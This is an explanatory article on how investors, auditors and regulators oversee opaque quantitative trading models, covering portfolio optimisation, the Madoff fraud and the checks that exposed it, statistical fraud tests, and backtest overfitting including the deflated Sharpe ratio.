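# Investor due diligence and risk oversight of opaque quantitative trading models

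## Quantitative trading models and the people who oversee them

A quantitative trading model is a computer program that turns data into forecasts and forecasts into trades, with little human choice of individual trades. Hedge funds, which are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy individuals, run many such programs, as do banks and the managers of ordinary stock funds. Much of the money comes from allocators, which are pension funds, endowments and other institutions that place capital with outside managers. An allocator has to decide whether to invest and later whether to stay invested, usually without examining the program. The model is opaque to the allocator if the manager keeps its workings secret or if they are too complex for anyone to interpret.

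*Inside the Black Box* (Narang, 2024) cites estimates that quantitative hedge funds managed more than $900 billion in 2017 and $445 billion (about 14% of all hedge-fund assets) in 2022. The two estimates presumably use different definitions of "quantitative". The book opens by describing a mid-sized fund that trades over $1.5 billion of stock a day in near silence. Its owner cannot give a compelling explanation of why the fund holds one stock and has bet against another, and spends the day monitoring the health of the overall strategy.

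### From forecast to portfolio

Most such systems have three main parts. The forecasting model, which practitioners call the alpha model, takes in prices, company accounts, analysts' estimates or even satellite images and produces an expected return for each stock. Each measured pattern that feeds it is called a signal. The risk model estimates how much each stock's return varies and how far the stocks move together. Some of that risk is specific to one company, and the rest comes from common factors such as an industry or a country. The optimizer weighs the forecasts against the risks and computes the portfolio. The manager AXA Rosenberg used these three parts, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). "The model" is often shorthand for a larger system, since many firms run tens or hundreds of models, as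 Pittman (2017) points out in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, and at some firms a portfolio manager may override the output.

The optimizer's rule goes back to Harry Markowitz's work of 1952. In the version that Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, call very popular, the computer looks for the portfolio with the highest score, where

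score = expected return − γ × variance.

Variance is the square of volatility, the standard deviation of returns. The number γ (gamma) sets how heavily risk counts against return.

Suppose a fund can hold only two stocks, A and B. The forecasting model expects 8% from A and 6% from B over the next year. According to the risk model each has a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.5, so they tend to move together but loosely. With γ set to 1, three candidate portfolios come out like this:

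| Share in A | Share in B | Expected return | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.0% | 0.0300 | 0.0400 |
| 75% | 25% | 7.5% | 0.0325 | 0.0425 |
| 100% | 0% | 8.0% | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

The 75/25 split is the best possible. For two stocks of equal volatility σ and correlation ρ, the best share in A is ½ + (A's forecast − B's forecast) ÷ (4γσ²(1 − ρ)), which here is ½ + 0.02 ÷ 0.08, or 75%. Real systems also subtract the cost of trading. If every dollar traded cost half a cent, a fund starting from 50/50 would stop at 62.5% in A, because further trades would cost more than they added.

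The formula also shows how sensitive the method is to its inputs. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the best portfolio puts 175% of the fund's capital into A, financed by selling B short (borrowing the stock and selling it, to profit if it falls) in an amount equal to 75% of capital. Lowering A's forecast from 8% to 7%, an error any forecaster could make, then cuts A's share to 112.5%. Some critics call the procedure a machine for maximizing estimation errors. Boyd and colleagues accept this criticism of a naive version, and recommend limits that keep the optimizer from relying fully on its inputs, such as a cap on borrowing or a ban on short sales. Pittman describes a typical limit that requires the portfolio to hold between 13% and 17% in an industry sector that makes up 15% of the client's benchmark index.

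Limits help less with a risk that the risk model leaves out. Sivaramakrishnan and Stubbs, of the risk-software firm Axioma, describe how an optimizer takes on large exposures to factors that the forecasts favor and the risk model omits, because in its calculations these exposures add return without adding risk.

Halving γ in the original two-stock example, whether on purpose or through a coding error, makes the best portfolio 100% A. The portfolio would also be 100% A if γ had stayed at 1 and the forecast for A had risen to 10%. An overseer who sees only the holdings therefore cannot tell a changed forecast from a broken risk control.

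### The basic measures of risk and return

A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies is a convenient benchmark. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (Edén Wallberg and Karolin, 2026) puts its average annual return for 2005 to 2025 at 10% and its annual volatility at 19%, so a typical year's return fell between −9% and 29%. Its worst drawdown, the fall from its highest point to date, was 55%, in the 2008 financial crisis. An investor who has lost 55% needs a gain of 122% to recover. The fund's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, was 0.45.

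An outsider can use even these simple figures to test a record for consistency. The fund in Narang's portrait made money on 60% of days and 85% of months. If daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve, winning on 60% of days implies an average daily gain of about a quarter of the daily volatility. Over a month of 21 trading days, the average gain grows 21-fold, but the volatility grows only by the square root of 21, about 4.6. The fund should then make money in roughly 88% of months, close to the reported 85%. The same calculation for a full year gives a Sharpe ratio near 4 before subtracting interest, about nine times that of the index fund. If the manager had reported gains on 60% of days and in 99% of months, an allocator would have had reason to ask whether prices were stale or invented, even without knowing any of the model's signals.

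Leverage is the size of a fund's positions relative to its capital. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes the "130/30" account, which on $100 million of capital holds $130 million of stocks and sells another $30 million short. Its positions total $160 million, for a leverage of 1.6. A market-neutral fund holds about as much stock as it sells short, say $100 million of each, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancel out.

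A market-neutral fund is only roughly hedged, and only against moves in the market as a whole. Factor exposure measures how far a portfolio moves with some shared influence. If cheap stocks fall 10% relative to expensive ones and the fund loses 3% as a result, its exposure to cheapness is 0.3. A fund that buys cheap companies and shorts expensive ones in equal dollars has no net position in the market but a large exposure to cheapness. Market-neutral funds can therefore be riskier than the name suggests, as investors learned in August 2007, when the press reported losses of 5% to 30% at some of the steadiest quantitative funds.

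### Secret signals and unexplained signals

Managers keep signals secret because copying erodes the profit. Suppose two near-identical companies trade 2% apart because index funds have had to buy one and not the other, and trading the pair costs 0.5%. A fund that spots this alone can sell the expensive stock, buy the cheap one and earn up to 1.5% when the gap closes. If a rival with the same signal trades a minute earlier and narrows the gap to 1%, the first fund can earn only 0.5%. Employees who work on forecasts therefore often have to sign long non-disclosure and non-compete agreements, as Edén Wallberg and Karolin note. Khandani and Lo add that disclosure is "clearly not in the best interests of their investors", so the secrecy that hinders investors' due diligence also protects their returns. Renaissance Technologies, the most successful firm of this type, avoided this conflict by managing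 its own money. Its Medallion fund took outside money only for its first five years, according to the CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) of Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm.

For other signals, the manager has no explanation to withhold. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), drawing on the same history, reports that by 1997 more than half of the signals Renaissance was finding were ones its own researchers could not fully understand. Robert Mercer, later co-head of the firm, regarded this as an advantage, because a pattern with an obvious reason attracts competitors. Reading the Markets' *Mallaby, More Money Than God* (2010) quotes him on signals that had worked for fifteen years and "make no sense. Otherwise someone else would have found them."

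Combining signals makes trading models even harder to explain. A signal that predicts tomorrow's direction correctly 51% of the time is hardly worth trading on its own, but a majority vote of a thousand such signals would be right about 74% of the time if they were independent. Real signals overlap, so the gain is smaller, but funds still benefit from combining many patterns too faint for anyone to explain one by one. *Decoding Stock Market with Quant Alphas* (2017) describes how funds merge large numbers of short-lived signals into one "mega-alpha" and trade only that. Purchases based on one signal then cancel sales based on another, which reduces trading costs but also means that a given trade may have no single reason behind it.

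Machine learning does the combining automatically. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) reports that models with very many variables have gradually replaced simple regressions in research on forecasting returns. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) mention return-forecasting neural networks with more than 30,000 parameters, the stored numbers that set how a model behaves. Still, Narang maintains that most ideas at quantitative funds rest on an economic rationale that would make sense to most people, even now that machine learning is everywhere in the industry. This would make a wholly unexplained strategy an extreme case.

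Disclosure cures secrecy, but it does not make a model interpretable. A manager can explain a secret signal to one trusted reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, whereas handing over an uninterpretable model may settle nothing, as a recent academic dispute shows. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that models with more parameters than observations predict the US stock market better than simple ones do. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) examines such a model when it turns a few variables into thousands and learns from only twelve months of data, and shows that its forecast is in effect a weighted average of recent returns. The forecasts amounted to a bet that recent movements would continue, and the bet was smaller when the input variables were volatile. Nagel then ran the method on artificial data in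 which price movements tended to reverse, and it produced the same bet and performed badly. *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Malamud and Kelly, 2025) replies that such challenges have little bearing on the original findings. The two sides disagreed even though both had the full method. Nagel's experiment with artificial data is still a promising kind of check, because it requires somebody to run the model but not to understand its parameters.

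### What each overseer can see and do

Allocators carry out investment due diligence, which covers the strategy, record and risks, and operational due diligence, which covers custody, valuation, audit, staff and controls. In an ordinary pooled fund, the allocator sees periodic returns, a letter, some summary exposures and whatever the manager says in meetings. It can refuse to invest, negotiate terms, or withdraw on set dates after giving notice. It can also infer something about the fund's positions from returns alone. MSCI, which sells risk models, offers one that estimates a hedge fund's factor exposures from its return history and peer group, and its research found that many managers do not fully hedge those exposures. However, these estimates describe past exposures, and a fund that trades daily can change its positions long before the change shows in monthly returns.

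A separately managed account gives the investor far more information and control than a pooled fund does. The investor owns the account, and the manager has authority only to trade in it. The investor sees every position, can write limits on leverage or industry weights into the contract, and can revoke the manager's authority without waiting for a withdrawal date. Managers give up some secrecy, since someone who watches the daily trades for long enough may work out some of the signals, and some managers refuse such accounts or accept only large ones. Pittman observes that managers often sort companies into their own groups, so a client and a manager can disagree about a portfolio's exposures even when both see every position.

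Inside the firm, a risk committee can order the traders to cut positions, and the board can replace the people in charge. Both can in principle ask for anything, including the code, but few directors can read it, and they depend on what the model's builders tell them.

A prime broker, the bank that lends to a hedge fund and holds its positions, sees more of the fund than most investors do. It knows the positions it finances, values them every day, and can demand more collateral or stop lending. But it does this to protect its own loan, and a fund that uses several prime brokers shows each one only part of its business. Khandani and Lo counted prime brokers among the few parties that held the primary evidence on the events of August 2007, and noted that they were not free to disclose it.

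A fund's administrator and auditor deal with its accounts and assets, and neither is expected to judge whether a trading signal works. The administrator keeps the fund's books and calculates the value of each investor's share, ideally from prices that the manager did not supply. The auditor examines the annual accounts and should confirm with outside parties that the assets exist.

Regulators have the strongest powers but use them least often on any one firm. The SEC can examine registered advisers, demand records, impose fines and bar people from the industry. Larger US advisers to private funds also file Form PF, a report on matters such as borrowing and exposures that is kept confidential, even from their investors.

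The same four questions apply to every case between 2003 and 2026 in which these overseers had to judge a model: what the overseer could see at the time, which check somebody made or failed to make, what that cost, and whether the check required any knowledge of the model's internals. An auditor can ask a custodian bank whether the securities are there without knowing how the model works, but Nagel needed the entire method to show what the complex forecaster was doing.

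## Madoff: a secret strategy that did not exist

Bernard Madoff ran a New York brokerage and had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. He also managed money for outside investors, who believed that he bought shares in large US companies and hedged them with options. In December 2008 he confessed that this second business was a Ponzi scheme, in which a manager pays earlier investors with money from later ones and invents the profits. He put the losses at $50 billion, according to the trade-press report *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence*. Like many quantitative managers, he would not let investors examine how he traded. He was not trading for them at all, and several outsiders suspected this years before he confessed.

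### What the strategy could have earned

Madoff called his method "split-strike conversion"; options traders call it a collar. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) quotes the description given by Fairfield Sentry, a feeder fund that passed its investors' money to him. According to the fund, Madoff would buy 40 to 50 stocks from the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, chosen to move closely with the index. He would then sell call options on the index, which oblige the seller to pay if the index rises above a set level, called the strike. He would put the proceeds toward buying put options, which pay their holder if the index falls below a lower strike.

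Suppose the index stands at 100, the call has a strike of 105, the put has a strike of 95, and both expire in a month. If the index drops to 90, the stocks lose 10, the put pays 5, and the fund is down 5. If the index climbs to 110, the stocks gain 10, the fund owes 5 on the call, and the fund is up 5. Between 95 and 105, neither option pays anything and the fund moves with the market. Given the S&P 500's volatility over Madoff's career, roughly three months in four end inside that range. A collar therefore does very little to smooth returns outside the extreme months.

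Bernard and Boyle simulated the strategy for the 215 months from December 1990 to October 2008, using S&P 500 options with strikes 5% above and below the index and ignoring trading costs. They compared the results with those Fairfield Sentry had reported.

| | Average annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated split-strike strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
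| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

The reported return was plausible, but the reported volatility was less than a quarter of what the strategy produced in the simulation. Even this simulation overstated the strategy's return, because it assumed the same implied volatility for puts and calls. In practice, investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so the puts had an average implied volatility of 20.34%, against 14.92% for the calls. A fund that buys puts and sells calls is therefore buying the relatively expensive options and selling the relatively cheap ones. With realistic prices, the simulated return was about five percentage points a year lower.

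The paper also derives limits for the strategy from standard option pricing theory. It assumes an index with a 10% expected return and 20% volatility, a 4% interest rate, and strikes at equal distances from the starting level. Under these assumptions, the strategy's Sharpe ratio over one year lies between 0.24 and 0.31. The same formula gives 0.29 for the index alone, so the options can barely improve on it. The strategy's correlation with the index never drops below 0.73, while Fairfield's was 0.3.

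These limits apply to a manager who runs the collar mechanically. A manager skilled at picking stocks or timing the market could exceed them, and Madoff's admirers credited him with that skill. Bernard and Boyle cite a calculation by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang that his stock-picking would have had to add 8.5% a year, before allowing for the true cost of the puts. They point out that such a skilled manager would hardly have needed to buy so much protection.

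Checking Fairfield's returns only for internal consistency would not have exposed the fraud. The fund reported an average gain of 0.84% a month, with a monthly volatility of 0.71%. If returns follow a bell curve, such a fund should make money in about 190 months out of 215. Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns* counts 198, a difference small enough to be chance. An investor had to compare the returns with something outside the record, such as the strategy that supposedly produced them.

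### The checks that outsiders made

In late 1999, Rampart Investment Management asked its employee Harry Markopolos to reverse-engineer Madoff's strategy so that the firm could offer the same thing. Markopolos writes in his *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of work in February 2000 convinced him that the returns were fraudulent. He had an unusually good basis for comparison because his firm had sold a similar product for several years. He told the SEC in an early submission that this product earned about two-thirds of the market's return and lost money when the market fell, though less than the market did. Madoff, by contrast, was reporting losses in 3 months out of 87. Markopolos wrote to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last submission, he listed some 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

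One of his objections was that the options market was too small. A manager who hedges billions of dollars of stock needs enough options to cover it, and exchanges publish how many contracts trade. Madoff Trustee's *Split-Strike Conversion IA Business Options Volume Analysis* (2026), a court exhibit in the litigation over Fairfield Sentry, compares the volumes in Madoff's records with actual market volumes. For 5 January 2000, his records show 53,463 contracts in one call option, but the whole market traded only 2,015. At $100 per index point, the contracts in his records would have covered about $4.1 billion of stock. For the next day, his records show 78,706 contracts in another call, 187 times the actual volume.

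Those counts come from Madoff's own records, which investors did not have at the time, but a customer could learn a surprising amount from an account statement. Renaissance Technologies, whose own funds were no less secretive, had money with Madoff through another hedge fund. An SEC (2003) exhibit reproduces emails among Renaissance staff with the names blacked out. On 13 November 2003, a portfolio manager, whom Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004* identifies as Nat Simons, told colleagues that he did not know how Madoff made money for them. He also could not see why Madoff let Fairfield collect $100 million a year in fees for what he considered doing nothing. He believed that the auditor was Madoff's brother-in-law. The investment had returned about 12% a year on average, but he calculated that losing all of it would wipe out 80% of that year's profits. He mainly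 feared a regulatory scandal, and he wanted to get out unless the firm could settle its doubts quickly.

Eight days later the risk manager tested the option volume and wrote, "None of it seems to add up." He generously assumed that half of all trading in S&P 100 options took place at the strikes on Madoff's statements, and that Madoff did all of it. The exchange could then have supported about $750 million, or some $2.1 billion if Madoff spread the trades over three days. Estimates within Renaissance of how much he managed ranged from $5 billion to $15 billion. Madoff might have been trading privately with dealers instead, but none of the dealers Renaissance asked had seen significant volume. Whoever took the other side would also have been losing steadily, since the clients' accounts always showed gains. The call strikes on the statements were also always the ones nearest to the market's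 closing level, which nobody knows until the close.

Renaissance did not treat this as proof. Varma's *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies* says that some staff wanted to exit the investment altogether, while others were reassured that Madoff had survived an SEC investigation. The firm halved its exposure and, according to Newsday, later got out entirely. Varma considers halving the exposure prudent, since a total loss after the cut would have cost about 40% of a year's profits. That reasoning holds if the danger was a scandal that might or might not happen, but if the risk manager's arithmetic was right, the money was already gone and Renaissance had no reason to leave half of it in place.

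Custody was the simplest thing to check. Fairfield's investors relied on accounts at Madoff's own brokerage, which claimed to execute the trades, held the assets and issued the statements. No independent custodian could confirm that the stocks existed. In December 2008, institutions that had stayed away told the trade press that they had objected to this lack of outside oversight and to the absence of a major auditor. *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns* (McElhaney, 2021) recounts that the advisory firm Aksia sent clients a report on Madoff's many warning signs in August 2007. Days after the arrest, the law firm Willkie advised managers with an affiliated custodian to be ready to explain who independently verified the assets (*The Madoff Scandal*, 2008). Madoff later recommended the same precaution to anyone looking into a Ponzi scheme, saying, "You must do a third-party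 check."

Checking Madoff's claims did not require knowing when or why he supposedly traded, but the volume test and the simulation relied on the strategy he named and the dates and strike prices on his statements. A fraudster who claimed to run an unexplained machine-learning model and disclosed only monthly returns would have given Markopolos and Renaissance far less information to test. Calling an outside custodian would have been an equally effective check in either case.

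### Why examiners and investors missed it

The SEC had more than enough warning. Its Inspector General, H. David Kotz, counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. One consisted of the Renaissance emails, which SEC examiners found in April 2004 while reviewing that firm. Kotz told the Senate that the agency had conducted two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's advisory business but had never verified his trades through an independent third party (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

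The SEC came close to uncovering the fraud several times. In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central register of who holds US securities, but they accepted copies from Madoff instead. In the examinations of 2004 and 2005, one team drafted a request for independent trade data but never sent it, reasoning that the data would take too long to review. An official on the other team wrote to a firm that Madoff said cleared his trades. The firm replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and nobody followed this up. After Markopolos's 2005 submission, enforcement staff asked the brokers' self-regulatory body whether Madoff had held options on a particular date. It reported that he had held none, and the staff did not follow this up either.

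Inexperience explains part of this. Many of the staff knew little about options, and the examiners looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders. A supervisor said they did so because "that was the area of expertise for my crew," according to the law firm Cooley's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*. Front-running involves real trades, so the examiners were assuming that Madoff's trades were real, which the complaints disputed. The enforcement staff also never sought a formal order of investigation. Without one they had no subpoena power and relied on what Madoff chose to hand over, as the SEC's chairman acknowledged after the collapse.

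Madoff's reputation also helped protect him from suspicion. "I think a lot of people just didn't believe" that he could be running a Ponzi scheme, Kotz said at the hearing, according to The Washington Times (2009). Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. Some Renaissance staff were reassured for the same reason. The SEC relied on its own earlier work. When the 2005 complaint arrived, an official wrote in an SEC (2005) email that these were "basically some of the same issues we investigated". Each party took the others' apparent satisfaction as evidence, although none had seen a trade confirmed.

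Some funds of funds, which pool clients' money and spread it over several managers, also invested with Madoff. Their clients paid them to check managers, so investing with Madoff meant vouching for him. Man Group, one of the largest hedge-fund firms, reported $360 million of exposure through its Swiss fund of funds. Feeder funds had a direct reason not to press Madoff too hard. Fairfield, for example, took 20% of profits and would lose that income by leaving. But Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*, first published in 2001, lists fund-of-funds executives among those who were already skeptical of the smooth returns. Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and declined to invest, even though they had no power to compel disclosure.

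### Research on operational due diligence

Madoff is a single, spectacular case, but Brown, Goetzmann, Liang and Schwarz studied whether checks on a manager's honesty and controls are useful in general. Their first study used Form ADV, a public disclosure of ownership, conflicts of interest and legal history. The SEC required most US hedge-fund managers to register and file the form for a few months in 2006, until a court struck down the rule. Funds with past legal or regulatory problems had more conflicts of interest and more concentrated ownership.

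For the second study, *Trust and Delegation* (2009), Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues obtained 444 due diligence reports that a specialist firm had written between 2003 and 2008, mostly for funds of funds. A report typically ran to 100 or 200 pages and cost $12,500. The firm interviewed the manager, who knew it would check the answers, and then compared them with the records of the administrator, the auditor, the courts and others. In 21% of cases the manager had misrepresented past legal or regulatory problems. In nearly 19% the firm could not verify the fund's assets or found a conflicting figure, and in 14% it could not verify performance or found a conflicting figure. One manager overstated the assets under management by more than $300 million in conversation.

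In 16% of cases the manager and the administrator gave different accounts of who must sign before cash can move, but this may often reflect ignorance of the paperwork rather than lying. The sample is also not random, because clients tended to order reports on large funds that had recently performed well, and possibly on funds they already distrusted. Brown and colleagues adjusted for this by first modeling which funds get a report.

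They then reduced each report to a single score for operational risk. The score weights the findings so that together they track, as closely as possible, fund traits that earlier research had linked to closure, such as small size, young age and weak returns. A major auditor and outside pricing of the portfolio lowered the score, while misstatements and in-house accounting raised it. Calculating the score requires no knowledge of how a fund picks its trades. Funds with high scores were more likely to fail afterward and earned less while they lasted, although for part of the sample "failure" means only that the fund stopped reporting to a database.

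In both studies, investors apparently ignored operational risk. Their money followed past returns, and reports tended to arrive just after a fund's returns and inflows had peaked. *Trust and delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion. Total inflows are a blunt measure of whether investors respond to a report, since only the client who paid for it sees it. But even public warnings can go unheeded. Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012) describes the Japanese manager AIJ, which claimed a gain of 241% since 2002. An industry newsletter had called its returns "unnaturally stable" in 2009, about three years before the scandal broke.

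### Statistical tests and false alarms

An investor who has only monthly returns can still test them for smoothing, which is one sign of tampering. If true returns are independent from month to month and a manager reports the average of this month's and last month's, the mean stays the same and the volatility falls by about 30%, which raises the Sharpe ratio by roughly 40%. Each true return then affects two successive reports, so the reported returns have a month-to-month correlation of 0.5 instead of zero. A subtler manager reports gains at once and spreads out only the losses. Bollen and Pool (2008), in *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry*, built a test for that pattern and found that such smoothing tends to precede fraud charges.

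Other tests check for signs of made-up returns. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) lists several that Bollen studied: too few losses, too many returns of exactly zero, long runs of identical returns, and no relation to any known trading style. Another is a kink at zero, where small losses are unusually rare and small gains unusually common, as would happen if someone had reported small losses as gains.

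*Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) tests whether such flags pick out bad funds. It compares the returns from 1994 to 2008 of 195 funds that had faced regulatory action or investor lawsuits with those of 8,575 funds that had not. Returns looked random in 51% of the funds charged with reporting violations and 23% of the funds with a clean record, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*. When Bollen and Pool combined all the flags into one score, almost half of the funds with reporting violations scored above the 90th percentile of the clean funds, according to Bilney's (2013) summary of the same title.

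That is a good result for such a simple test, but it would flag many honest managers. A cutoff at the 90th percentile flags a tenth of the clean funds by construction, or about 860. Even if the test caught half of all 195 problem funds, a generous assumption because the one-half figure covers only those with reporting violations, it would catch fewer than 100. About nine in ten flagged funds would then have no violation on record. Some of these may be undetected frauds, as Bollen suggests. Others probably hold assets that seldom trade, so their prices move slowly even when reported honestly. The test would also miss half of the funds with known reporting violations.

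A test built around one claimed strategy can be much more precise. Euromoney's *Risk management madoff returns made up* describes how the risk-software firm Riskdata searched a hedge-fund database for risk profiles like Madoff's. Most of the matches were Madoff's own funds or their feeders. By then, however, Riskdata knew what profile to look for, which investors screening for the next fraud will not.

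The general flags are therefore best used to decide which funds to question. When a fund shows them, the chance that it has a recorded violation rises from about 2% to about 10%. That is far too low to justify an accusation, but high enough to justify asking an independent custodian or administrator whether the assets exist. Even with that answer, the investor will not know whether a genuine record came from skill or from a model fitted too closely to past data.

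## Quantopian's 888 algorithms: what a backtest proves

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data, and it can mislead even when nobody is lying. A researcher who tries enough rules on the same ten years of prices will find some that fit chance patterns in those years. The best of them will look excellent and then disappoint on new data, a problem known as backtest overfitting. Outsiders can seldom measure this because managers show them the winning backtest and not the failed ones.

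Quantopian, a Boston company, let anyone write a trading algorithm in Python on its website and test it on historical prices. It had about 85,000 members in July 2016 and directed $250 million, according to *Combining Independent Smart Beta Strategies for Portfolio Optimization* (2018). The company gave capital to algorithms that met its conditions over a sustained period, such as a Sharpe ratio above 1 and returns that responded only weakly to the S&P 500. Members ran their backtests on Quantopian's own system, so the company could count them all and see the failures as well as the successes.

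### How the algorithms did on new data

In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and two colleagues, all of whom worked at Quantopian, compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their performance on later market data, which the algorithms' developers could not have used for tuning. They found that an algorithm's backtested Sharpe ratio was almost useless for predicting how it would do afterward. Its volatility and worst drawdown in the backtest predicted this better, as did whether it hedged its positions. A machine-learning model that combined many features like these predicted better still. These features describe an algorithm's behavior, so Quantopian could use them without understanding why the algorithm traded.

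The weak link between the two Sharpe ratios is weaker evidence against backtests than it seems, because short periods produce noisy results. Quantopian required at least six months of out-of-sample data before deploying an algorithm, a number that Wiecki calls "rather arbitrary" in a guest blog post. Over six months, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. About one in four algorithms with a true Sharpe ratio of zero would show a ratio above 1 over six months.

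Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more often a member had backtested an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Noise is a less plausible explanation for this, since it should affect heavily and lightly tested algorithms alike. The members who ran the most backtests may have differed in other ways, perhaps by favoring complicated strategies, but the pattern is what overfitting would produce.

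More recent work covers products that banks and asset managers sell to institutions. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, followed 1,726 rule-based strategies from ten firms, using data from the asset manager that employs him. Rescaled to a volatility of 10%, the average strategy returned 4.1% in the last year of its backtest and 1.0% in its first live year. Its Sharpe ratio fell by about three-quarters, from 0.41 to 0.10. An earlier study of 215 strategies promoted by investment banks, summarized by Alpha Architect (2018), found a median deterioration of 73%. Both declines are larger than the 50% cut to backtested performance that *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) mentions as a common rule of thumb. Liu's figures exclude trading costs.

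Liu attributes the deterioration mainly to timing. He compared each strategy with the average of others of its type, such as momentum strategies, which buy what has recently risen. After this adjustment, a good backtest predicted almost nothing about live performance. Strategies launched after an unusually good run for their type deteriorated by over four percentage points more than those launched after a bad run. A firm can therefore run an honest backtest, after very few trials, and still mislead its clients by launching the product at the end of a boom. An allocator can guard against this by comparing the backtest with the returns of similar strategies over the same years.

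### The best of many worthless strategies

A researcher who tests one variable usually requires a t-statistic of 2, meaning that the estimated effect is twice its standard error. Chance alone produces a value that far from zero only about 5% of the time. *Backtesting* gives the example of a researcher who tries 100 variables. If all of them are worthless, about five will still pass, so the researcher needs a stricter threshold.

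For trading strategies, the corresponding threshold is the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies should reach by luck:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − c) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))].

N is the number of independent strategies tried, and σ is the standard deviation of their measured Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 because a standard bell-curve variable has a 99% chance of being below 2.33. The constant e is 2.718, and c is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.577. The formula is an approximation for N > 1.

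In a four-year backtest, chance alone gives worthless strategies Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. With 100 such strategies, the two inverse values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 2.53. The best strategy should therefore have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.27, nearly three times that of the S&P 500 fund described earlier.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio (σ = 0.5) |
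|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 |

The first few trials do most of the damage. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 raises the expected best by only about half.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this threshold into a test, which also allows for returns that do not follow a bell curve:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g₃ × SR + ¼ × (g₄ − 1) × SR²) ).

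SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio, and T is the number of returns used to calculate it. SR and SR₀ must match the frequency of the returns, so daily returns require daily ratios. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis g₄ measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a bell curve. Φ is the standard normal distribution, which converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually want a value of at least 0.95.

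Suppose the best of the 100 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over four years of daily returns that follow a bell curve. It scores 0.999 if it is treated as the only strategy tried, with SR₀ set to zero, but only 0.68 if it is treated as the best of 100. In the second case, it would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 to reach 0.95. Neither score is the probability that the strategy works, which also depends on how many good strategies there were to find.

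Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, ran a search of this kind with a language model and logged every trial. The model, GPT-4.1, proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks, and Gencay's software tested them on data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding the stocks. After 102 trials, the luck threshold was 1.21 and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On data from 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

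Another common test, the "probability of backtest overfitting", did not detect this failure. It repeatedly splits the past data into two halves, picks the best strategy on one half, and measures how often that strategy falls below the median on the other. For Gencay's search, this happened in 1% of splits. The winner kept its rank because most of the other strategies were losing money, so its high rank was little evidence that it would be profitable.

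The deflated Sharpe ratio can also be too strict. In five smaller repeat searches, every winning strategy made money on the later data, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed the deflated Sharpe test. Four or five years of data is too little to distinguish a moderate edge from luck, though these strategies also did little better than holding the stocks.

### How long a live record must be

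Live returns avoid the selection problem if the allocator starts counting after choosing the manager. But they accumulate slowly. The t-statistic of a record is roughly

t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years).

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and one with a true ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. The high-speed fund from the opening section, with a ratio near 4, would need three months.

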